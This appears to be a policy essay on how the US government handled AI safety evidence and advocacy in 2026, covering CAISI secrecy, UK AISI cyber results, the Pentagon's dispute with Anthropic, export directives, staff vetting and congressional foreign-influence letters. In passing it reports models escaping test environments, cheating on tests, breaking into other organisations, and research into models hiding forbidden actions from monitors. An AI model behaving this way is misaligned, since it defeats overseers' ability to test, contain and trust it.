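The two most recent items are about methods. NIST's autumn news lists the practices for incidents in training and testing. They deal with a period in which several models have escaped their test environments, so they are relevant to loss of control. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring the extra help a person gets from a model (*uplift*), is open for comment until February. Critics without a clearance can read and criticize this draft, but not the NSA's benchmark.

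CAISI still publishes methods, and it published two reports on Chinese models after the halt, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the change when it wrote in November that the unit had "stopped publishing its research". None of the evaluations that NIST lists from after the halt covers an American model.

Commercial confidentiality explains this pattern better than national security does. CAISI needs an American company's cooperation to test a model before release, and the company will want confidentiality in return, but CAISI can download a Chinese model without permission. National security explains the pattern poorly because a model that anyone can download is more useful to an attacker. Confidentiality still cannot explain the missing findings on Chinese propaganda, because no American company had a secret to protect there.

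### UK AISI as a comparison

UK AISI also tests American models before release, but it has continued to publish results about them. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the hardest cyberattack test it had designed so far. The test simulates the network of a company with valuable research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, the test took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help.

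The institute openly reported that both models had carried out original security research, which it had not seen before. It called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and said it had no evidence that the acceleration in cyber abilities would slow down. The test had no human defenders and none of the usual safeguards, so it doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company through OpenAI's ordinary service. The institute published these limits with the result.

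Britain's record weakens the argument that governments would help attackers by naming American models in cyber findings. It also shows that confidentiality agreements do not always prevent publication. UK AISI published these results without giving instructions for the attack, separating findings from details as Obama's classification order recommends.

The comparison has limits. OpenAI may not have minded the result much, since some customers will want to buy a model that solves the hardest test. Britain also has less to lose from bad news about OpenAI, an American company. Each government has published most readily about foreign models, and UK AISI has also published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A better test would be whether UK AISI published bad news about a frontier model from a British developer with close ties to the cabinet.

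### Which safety views lost evidence

The American government has withheld its criteria for testing frontier models and nearly all of its findings about American ones, but it has not stopped outsiders from commenting on either. Budd, Khanna, Marcus and the civil-liberties groups all objected under their own names. Former officials feared repercussions for their old colleagues, which suggests that people inside the testing unit are less free to speak, although civil servants in many agencies have reason to be careful about what they tell reporters.

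The view that AI harms particular groups lost official support first, and secrecy played no part in that. NIST removed fairness from its partners' agreement and Britain excluded bias from its testing body's work, so neither body now offers much evidence to people who hold this view. They can still get evidence from universities and non-profits, because testing whether a public model discriminates requires no special access. Toh argued in the Associated Press article that treating model safety as a national-security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He was free to say this but had no recent CAISI figures on those subjects to cite.

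The view that AI misuse is dangerous may have lost the most public evidence, judged by the number of withheld results, because CAISI mainly tests for misuse. But people who hold this view have less need to persuade anyone, because the officials who read the secret results already agree with them. The government also still publishes new methods for measuring misuse risk.

People who want to slow AI development depend more on public evidence, because the officials who can see the secret results mostly disagree with them. They need evidence about the leading models, which are American. They can quote UK AISI on hacking ability, but for anything that only CAISI or the NSA has tested, they have to rely on what the developers choose to say.

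The record on loss of control is mixed. CAISI's mission and the NSA's threshold both leave it out, but the practices for handling incidents partly cover it, and a post on CAISI's research blog discusses models that cheat on tests. UK AISI's observation that OpenAI's models did unexpected research of their own is also useful to people concerned about loss of control. They have lost less than critics of discrimination have, probably because security agencies worry about a model that breaks into computers, whatever the cause.

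The case for cooperation with China is strongest if both countries' models fail in the same ways, because each country would then gain from the other's research on safeguards. The Kimi K3 report describes how one Chinese model's safeguards failed but includes no American result for comparison, so supporters of cooperation can't use it on its own to show that the failures are shared.

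## Case reports: the 2026 actions against Anthropic and the vetting of AI staff

CAISI and the NSA mostly affected AI researchers by withholding evidence. In 2026 the US government also acted against one AI developer, Anthropic. In February and March it shut the company out of military work after a dispute about how the military could use its models, and in June it barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The dispute over military use went to two courts, where judges have had to decide whether officials punished Anthropic for its position on AI safety.

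### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin recounts that the Pentagon then granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

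In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. His argument combined a finding about how Claude behaves with an opinion about what a government should do with it.

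Both sides argued in public. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered in a memorandum that every AI contract allow any lawful use, and dismissed "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI. The same month Amodei published an essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". When they met on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

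The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred companies that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety research. On 3 March he formalized the designation under two statutes.

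### The Pentagon's reasons

The written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military more than the law did, and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called in real time. He also complained that Anthropic had grown hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted press articles to the court that identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

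Some of the government's concerns deserve to be taken seriously. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will do what he asks, and a refusal during an operation could kill people. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

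However, this concern is mainly a reason to buy a different model, which the Pentagon was always free to do and Anthropic had offered to help with. It does not explain why an agency that supervises mortgage lenders had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the army could no longer buy Anthropic's software for its own accounts department.

### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it *would* have done the same without the speech, not merely that it *could* have.

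The government argued that a contract negotiation isn't protected speech. Lin replied that Anthropic had been debating the proper limits on government use of AI, which is a matter of public concern even when a contract depends on it. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people.

Much of the evidence about motive came from the officials themselves. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised the risk. Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and called its stance incompatible with American principles. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them.

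The government's best reply was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was penalised only after it refused a contract term. Lin answered this partly by citing the government's statement in its own filings that officials feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have protected the company. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a company that signed willingly might have seemed more trustworthy. But Lin also pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for two years while agencies praised Claude, and that nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public.

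The government's security case changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he cited only the risk from updates. Anthropic had given evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see, change or switch off a model running on Pentagon systems. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

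The statute was a further problem because it covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, which Lin read as meaning covert acts, such as hidden code. Any supplier of opaque software could in theory do that. She found that Anthropic differed from other such suppliers only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

Lin did not decide whether officials had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, because finding retaliation was enough. The ruling therefore establishes that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it, but not that the government would have tolerated the opposite criticism. The ruling also did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Lin distinguished an earlier case in which the government kept an executive order despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points, because that order had a real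 security basis and contained no retaliatory language. Officials who want to punish a critic may respond to this distinction by putting less in writing.

In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), Clay Calvert of the conservative American Enterprise Institute saw the ruling as a lesson about flimsy security claims and hostile social media posts. The government won the other case eight days after he published this.

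### The appeals court ruling

Anthropic separately challenged the second designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

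On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function and treated the supplier's reasons as irrelevant. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState.

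This reading matters for other developers too, because training a model to refuse some requests is one of the most common safety techniques. A developer can now train refusals openly, for reasons the court accepts as sincere, and still meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims.

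The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's advocacy on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk the supply-chain-risk label.

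The two courts described the technology differently. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both can be partly right, because Anthropic can't interfere with a model the Pentagon is already running but decides how to train the next one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim about deployed models by then, and that the majority relied on Anthropic's control of training and possible updates.

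| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's ban across all agencies, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and the first designation | The second designation, under FASCSA |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
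| Result | Permanent injunction against the measures | Designation stays in force |

The statutes differ enough for both courts to be right about them. The findings on speech are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel. The D.C. Circuit was considering a narrower measure, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for it. A refused contract term is a much better explanation for that measure than for a ban on all business with military suppliers. But Lin found both the ban and the first designation retaliatory, and that designation's legal effect was similarly narrow.

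On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Until the court or the Pentagon lifts the restriction, military contractors have to keep Anthropic's products out of their work for the department.

### Would the opposite safety view have been treated the same?

Anthropic lost business for acting on a safety view, and the courts disagree about whether it also lost business for stating one. The difference may not matter much for a company, because a developer that argues against autonomous weapons and then supplies them will find it hard to persuade anyone.

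The requirement to accept all lawful uses applies to every supplier, but in practice it burdens only those who think some lawful uses are dangerous. A company that believes its models are ready for autonomous weapons can sign the contract without having to choose between its opinion and its revenue. The requirement therefore disadvantages one viewpoint even if the D.C. Circuit's account is right and nobody was punished for speaking.

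It is less certain whether the penalty also depended on the view. As the D.C. Circuit reads FASCSA, it would also cover a supplier that refused to let the military use its model to monitor soldiers for politically incorrect remarks. It is hard to imagine Hegseth accusing that supplier of betrayal, though nobody can test this.

Some evidence suggests that officials would tolerate a company that talked about safety. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If he was right, a company could express concern about safety as long as the concern did not limit what the military could do. But OpenAI may instead have won real safeguards by negotiating differently, in which case the view itself was less of a problem than Anthropic believed.

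The government's other dealings with Anthropic make a better comparison because they involve the same speaker. In April 2026 the company announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed officials before giving outsiders access. White House officials held talks with Amodei that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes as "productive and constructive", and according to news reports in the court record, the NSA was already using the model. The government therefore worked with Anthropic when the company's concern was that hostile actors would misuse AI. Less than two months earlier, Trump had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" for worrying about what the government itself might do. The comparison isn't perfect, because Mythos was also a product that officials badly wanted.

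Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies told Lin that the measures would chill professional debate about the risks of AI. Trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 if the measures stood. Losses that large could make another developer's board reluctant to let its chief executive write essays about surveillance.

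But many people did speak. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in March and another in April. That April, groups including former military leaders, 149 former judges and Catholic theologians filed more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic, while only one brief supported the government. The government also told Lin that Anthropic continued to speak freely and that its valuation had risen. She attributed this to her injunction, which had restored the situation that existed before February. Her explanation is plausible for the company's revenue, but Amodei published his refusal before any court had protected him, knowing what Hegseth had threatened.

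### The directive on foreign nationals

In June 2026, while both cases were under way, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both models went offline worldwide, possibly because a company that sells access over the internet rarely knows its customers' citizenship. The department ended the directive on 30 June.

The legal basis was export control, including the deemed-export rule. That rule applies more naturally to an engineer who can read a model's code than to a customer who types in questions and sees neither the code nor the weights. The fundamental research exclusion offered little help, because a scientist who has lost access to a model has no results to publish.

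The security rationale was stronger than in the supply-chain case. Officials feared misuse of Mythos, and a foreign intelligence service needs only one customer account to attempt it. However, citizenship is a poor guide to who is dangerous. As written, the directive covered both a British government tester and a Chinese military hacker, and the hacker was more likely to have an American accomplice, whom a rule based on foreign citizenship would not cover.

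The directive restricted use of the models but did not stop anyone from publishing an opinion. It still affected safety research, much of which involves using models. A Canadian student testing whether Mythos 5 hides forbidden actions from its monitors would have had to stop. She could have published her existing results and criticised the directive freely, but she could not have run an experiment that might answer a sceptical reviewer. Anthropic's foreign employees were in a worse position, because they lost access to models they might have helped build, while their American colleagues could continue without them once the models were available internally.

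Security researchers objected to the directive in a protest letter because people who defend computer systems use capable models to find flaws before attackers do. The letter is evidence that the directive did not frighten its critics into silence, although someone whose visa depends on an American employer had more to lose by signing than a citizen did.

Any effect on which views could be voiced would have been indirect. Researchers who study loss of control often need the newest model, because the behaviour they study may not appear in weaker ones, while those who study discrimination can usually work with an older model. A year-long ban would therefore have hindered research on loss of control more. A ban of less than a month probably delayed some experiments but ended few.

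The directive's timing is weak evidence that it was a second punishment for the dispute with the Pentagon. Other parts of the government were by then working with Anthropic on Mythos, and officials who wanted to hurt the company would have had little reason to relent so soon. A better test is how the Commerce Department treats a rival with an equally capable model and friendlier relations with the Pentagon. If capability was the reason for the directive, that rival should face the same restriction.

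### Vetting laboratory staff

The directive sorted people by nationality, whereas proposals to vet the staff of AI laboratories would examine each person individually. These proposals became more urgent in October 2026, when prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer. A charge is not a conviction, and one case is little evidence of how common such problems are. But the concern behind vetting doesn't depend on that case. An employee who can copy a model's weights could give a foreign government, in a single file, something that cost billions of dollars to make, and no later export control would get it back.

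| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clearances for company staff who do classified work | In force |
| Export licences for foreign staff who see controlled technology | In force |
| Ban on foreign nationals using two Anthropic models | Ended 30 June |
| Vetting of laboratory staff who do no classified work | Proposed |

Risk-based vetting would match the checks to the damage a person could do. A subscription salesperson might need only an ordinary employment check, while someone who can copy weights or change how a model is trained would face a closer investigation of their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, with repeat checks for as long as they have that access.

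Investigating only employees with sensitive access can reduce the number of innocent people flagged, as an example with invented numbers shows. A laboratory has 4,000 employees, including four spies, and its investigations catch three out of four spies but wrongly flag 2% of innocent people. If it investigates everyone, it flags three spies and about 80 innocent employees. If only 400 employees, including all four spies, can access the model weights, investigating just those 400 flags three spies and about eight innocent employees. The laboratory would still need to watch for spies who start in a less sensitive job and transfer.

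Who would be excluded depends on the vetting system officials choose. If they copied the clearance system, nearly all foreign nationals would be ineligible, however trustworthy they were. A scheme that assessed individuals could admit many of them, but people with relatives or long-standing colleagues in China would probably still find it harder to pass. Some researchers would refuse to disclose details of their private lives and could leave for universities, where they would have less access to unreleased models.

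Such a scheme would disproportionately affect safety researchers. They may need to examine a model's weights or retrain it to find out whether it is concealing something, and that work would put them in the most closely vetted group. A colleague who designs the product's website could hold the same opinions without being investigated.

Vetting doesn't have to consider opinions, and a spy has good reason to voice conventional ones. The danger is that investigators may take dissent as a sign of a grudge. Suppose two engineers have the same access and equally clean records, but one has written an essay arguing that her employer should stop building more capable models, while the other has written that it should move faster. An investigator looking for disgruntled employees may want to interview the first engineer again. If she loses her access afterwards, she may never learn whether the essay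 was the reason, and her colleagues may become reluctant to write their own. A rule that lawful opinions don't count, with written reasons for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company, would reduce this risk without making it easier to steal a model.

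## Congressional letters and inquiries into AI advocacy

Members of Congress can put pressure on people whom no vetting scheme would cover, such as campaigners who have never seen an unreleased model. Since late 2023 they have sent letters about who does AI safety research, who lobbies for AI regulation and who pays for opposition to data centres. Some wanted better science, while others suggested that the people making an argument were working for a foreign power.

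### What each kind of inquiry can compel

| Tool | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|
| Letter or document request | Nothing, though lying to a committee's investigators is a crime |
| Subpoena | Produce the documents or testify, or risk prosecution or a civil suit |
| Referral to the Justice Department or the tax authorities | Nothing at first, because the agency decides whether to investigate |

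A letter alone may achieve little. In April 2026, Representative Lloyd Doggett and his co-signers sent the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sixteen questions about its treatment of tax-exempt organisations. The IRS had answered none of them by September, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Doggett (2026).

A letter from a committee chair is harder to ignore because a subpoena can follow. In May 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee (2026), which writes tax law, reminded a lawyer for Tricontinental, a left-wing research institute, that in 1927 the Supreme Court had upheld Congress's power to compel information. RedState reports that Tricontinental and two related groups refused the committee's requests for documents, and that the committee issued subpoenas in July.

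A referral can bring a group to prosecutors' attention without a committee vote. In 2020 Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, asked the Environmental Protection Agency whether some environmental groups should register as foreign agents. The agency's head replied that he would pass the matter to the Justice Department, according to *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, a list kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

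### How FARA decides who must register

The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register if they do political work in the United States for a *foreign principal*, at its order or request or under its direction or control. Foreign principals include governments, but also a British charity or an American citizen who lives in Shanghai. Political work includes almost anything meant to influence American officials or the public on policy. Registered agents can keep saying the same things, but they must disclose whom they work for, what they do and what they are paid. Wilfully failing to register carries up to five years in prison.

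Foreign money alone does not make someone a foreign agent. Suppose a Canadian foundation pays 60% of an American group's budget and lets it choose its own work. The group probably doesn't have to register if it decides on its own to lobby for a pause in AI development, but it probably does if the foundation asks it to lobby for a particular bill. Many real cases fall between these two, because funders make suggestions, and a federal appeals court has said only that a "request" lies somewhere between a command and a plea.

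The law exempts scholarly and scientific work but not political activity. It therefore poses little risk to a professor who studies how models deceive their testers, but a research institute that also lobbies has to consider on whose behalf it is lobbying.

Prosecutions under FARA are rare, and in February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring them only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Politicians accuse people of violating it much more often. ICNL's list goes back to 2018 and includes letters from both parties, though Republicans wrote most of the recent ones.

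### The 2023 letter on safety research

On 14 December 2023, leading members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute, to ask how it would choose the outside researchers it planned to fund. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, led the effort, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023).

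The lawmakers complained that NIST had announced no competition for the money. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that they also doubted the quality of the research and wrote that outside safety groups often "hide behind secrecy". The article identified the planned partner as RAND, a large policy research organisation, which the lawmakers had not named. NIST confirmed that it had received the letter. Five days after the letter's date, it asked outside experts for advice on testing AI models. *Wired*, in an article reposted by AIPressRoom, could not establish whether this was a response to the letter.

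Lawmakers could have asked these questions about any field, and the answers would have helped outsiders judge the research. The demand for stronger evidence was probably harder to meet for people worried about loss of control, since they were making claims about systems that did not exist yet. But that difficulty comes from their subject, and a funding agency ought to ask about it.

### Senator Cruz's letters

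Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, in September 2024 to ask what part RAND had played in drafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited press reports that RAND staff had written parts of the order, and noted that RAND had received $16 million in a year from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

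Cruz called the safety standards required by the presidential order "woke", then asked RAND to identify every employee, fellow and contractor who had worked on the order. The public has a legitimate interest in who drafts a presidential order, but a junior researcher could reasonably worry about appearing on that list.

In a November letter to the attorney general, Cruz argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered under FARA (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Its staff had lobbied in Washington, commented on proposed federal policies and spoken at a Senate forum. It was also hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

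Cruz had a serious legal argument but stated it badly. He quoted the statute as if an organisation must register when a foreign principal pays most of its costs. In the full text, the phrase about funding describes someone who gives an agent instructions, so the agent must still be acting on instructions. He also called the Centre a foreign principal and said it should register, but the duty to register falls on agents. He could have argued more simply that the Centre's American branch, or its staff when they lobbied in Washington, were acting for a British organisation.

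The Centre's opinions seem to have helped make it a target. Cruz complained that it "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He also named Yoshua Bengio, who had warned about automated fake news, and wrote that people who "peddle such hyperbole" wanted control over information. These opinions are irrelevant under FARA, which would apply equally to a British group lobbying against AI regulation, but Cruz named no such group.

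The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) announced that Senator Cruz was urging an investigation. In the letter itself, he asked only for documents, such as any correspondence between the Justice Department and the Centre about registration. No case against the Centre has become public. But the law firm Wiley described the letter to its clients in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), so other foreign-funded groups could have become more cautious without hearing from Cruz.

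### The 2026 letters on data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Many Americans oppose new ones because of electricity bills, water use and pollution. A ban on new data centres would probably slow AI development, so their opposition overlaps with the wish to slow it, although opposing data centres isn't one of the five safety views.

On 4 June 2026 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two subcommittee chairmen wrote to the FBI's director and the president's science advisers, asking for a briefing within two weeks on foreign campaigns against data centres. The committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts* quotes Guthrie as saying that Americans deserve to know who is paying for "the disinformation campaign". It cites reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute,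 a think tank, and Power the Future, a right-leaning group.

Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*, points out that these reports describe shared funders, similar messages and similar ideologies, but do not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for moratoriums, called the accusations "disingenuous attacks". When asked whether he was worried that China was funding the opposition, Trump said he wasn't.

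On 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate a network of non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, 2026). Cotton acknowledged that Americans had valid concerns about data centres. He also noted that nobody in the network had been charged under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA).

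Some of Cotton's evidence was weak. He wrote that investigations had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster", but cited no source for this. *Six Key Moments* (2026), the House Ways and Means Committee's account of a hearing on foreign influence, describes the money as Singham's. Cotton also wrote that foreign-funded charities had moved more than $2 billion into American advocacy. A witness at that hearing put foreign money in the non-profit sector at $2.7 billion, and the two donors she named were Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and Christopher Hohn, who is British. Most of the money in Cotton's figure may therefore be European.

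Cotton also cited a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had recently hosted, objecting that two of its four speakers were affiliated with the Chinese government. He did not claim that the panel had discussed data centres. Of the 2026 letters, his comes closest to treating concern about loss of control, or cooperation with Chinese scientists, as a sign of foreign influence. An American researcher might well hesitate to accept an invitation to the next such panel.

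Gooden and five other House Republicans wrote to the Justice Department on 21 July (Office of Rep. Lance Gooden, 2026). The only suspects they named were Singham, his network and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small party that they linked to him. They named no AI safety research organisation, but they asked whether any organisation that lobbies or campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should be registered under FARA.

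That request covers groups on both sides of several debates. It covers both a safety group that wants to restrict chip sales to China and a chipmaker that wants to sell more, because both campaign on export controls. It would also cover a group that wants a pause enforced through limits on large data centres, but not one that campaigns only for better testing. None of them would have to register unless they had a foreign principal. The request might still worry a safety group with a British donor, even though it gives no reason to suspect such a group.

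The Justice Department may not have needed the letter to pursue Singham. Gooden and his co-signers cited a Fox News report that a grand jury was already investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups.

On 22 September Jason Smith, who chairs Ways and Means, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the Treasury secretary and the head of the IRS. According to RedState, they asked whether tax-exempt groups had knowingly served foreign interests and whether intermediaries had hidden the source of the money. They cited a claim by the Bitcoin Policy Institute that the Party for Socialism and Liberation was involved in 21 campaigns in 14 states, and that these had contributed to ten moratoriums and a permanent ban. Those figures do not show how many of the places would have acted anyway. Nomani and Mizell's *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers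 race* (2026) seems to imply in its title that opposition already existed.

Smith told NOTUS that he wants offending groups to lose their tax-exempt status. Nathaniel Moran, a member of Smith's committee who also signed Gooden's letter, had argued at the February hearing that the aim was to stop subsidising covert foreign agents, not to curb free speech. The government doesn't have to subsidise anyone's advocacy, but it isn't allowed to grant or withdraw a tax exemption because of a group's viewpoint. A letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) objected to reports that Treasury officials planned to target left-leaning groups, and cited a law that bars senior officials from requesting audits of particular taxpayers. The Treasury secretary could therefore face legal difficulty if he acted on Smith and Moolenaar's request himself.

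The House Ways and Means Committee had meanwhile approved bills to increase disclosure of foreign funding (*Ways and Means Committee Approves Legislation Boosting Transparency, Accountability in Tax-Exempt Sector*, 2026). Martinez (2026) warned in *Expanding IRS Data Collection Powers Would Harm Donor Privacy, Taxpayers* that the proposals threatened donors' privacy.

All four letters rely on the Bitcoin Policy Institute, so they provide much less independent evidence than four separately sourced letters would. The institute also promotes bitcoin, and many bitcoin-mining companies now rent out data centres for AI.

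### What OpenAI found

There is better evidence that some Chinese operators tried to influence the debate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on the day of Cotton's letter, reported that the company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as ordinary Americans and wrote posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients.

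OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and most posts received little or no engagement. It called the debate over data centres legitimate and wrote that foreign operators often exploit "sincerely held beliefs". Some of the posts linked to real news stories about electricity prices. OpenAI did not claim that ordinary opponents of data centres were working for China or had been deceived by it, and its report does not mention Singham. The company needs data centres and would benefit if the public distrusted people who oppose them, which makes its caution more credible.

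In August the social network X found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to RedState, but only about 200 of them were posting about data centres and electricity. FDD (2026), a think tank that takes the threat seriously, points to a 2022 case in which Chinese accounts posed as Texans to oppose rare-earth processing plants. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reports that independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin.

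Lawmakers were right to ask about covert accounts, and an investigation of those accounts would not restrict any American's opinion. But most of the lawmakers who wrote letters also wanted investigators to look at American advocacy groups because of what those groups opposed. Cotton asked only about foreign influence against data centres. Gooden's questions were broad enough to cover supporters too, but his letter named only opponents as suspects. Supporters can also have foreign backers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The United Arab Emirates isn't a rival like China, but neither is Britain, and Cruz had been willing to pursue a British charity.

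### Inquiries that help safety critics

Congress has also directed inquiries at AI companies. On 10 August 2026, 19 House members called for immediate open hearings after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wanted the companies' chief executives to answer questions under oath and independent experts to testify about the dangers. They raised concerns about job losses and warned that more advanced models could cause a much larger catastrophe, a warning close to the loss-of-control view.

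The signatories had no power to call a hearing, so they had to ask the Republican Speaker for one. One signatory, Valerie Foushee, had also signed the 2023 letter to NIST, so a lawmaker can doubt the quality of safety research and still take the danger seriously.

In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported. He had asked the Justice Department that February to investigate the funding of protests against immigration enforcement, so the same politician may help one group of critics and put pressure on another. Like the Budd and Khanna letters about CAISI, these inquiries could reveal findings that people without access to the companies' models need.

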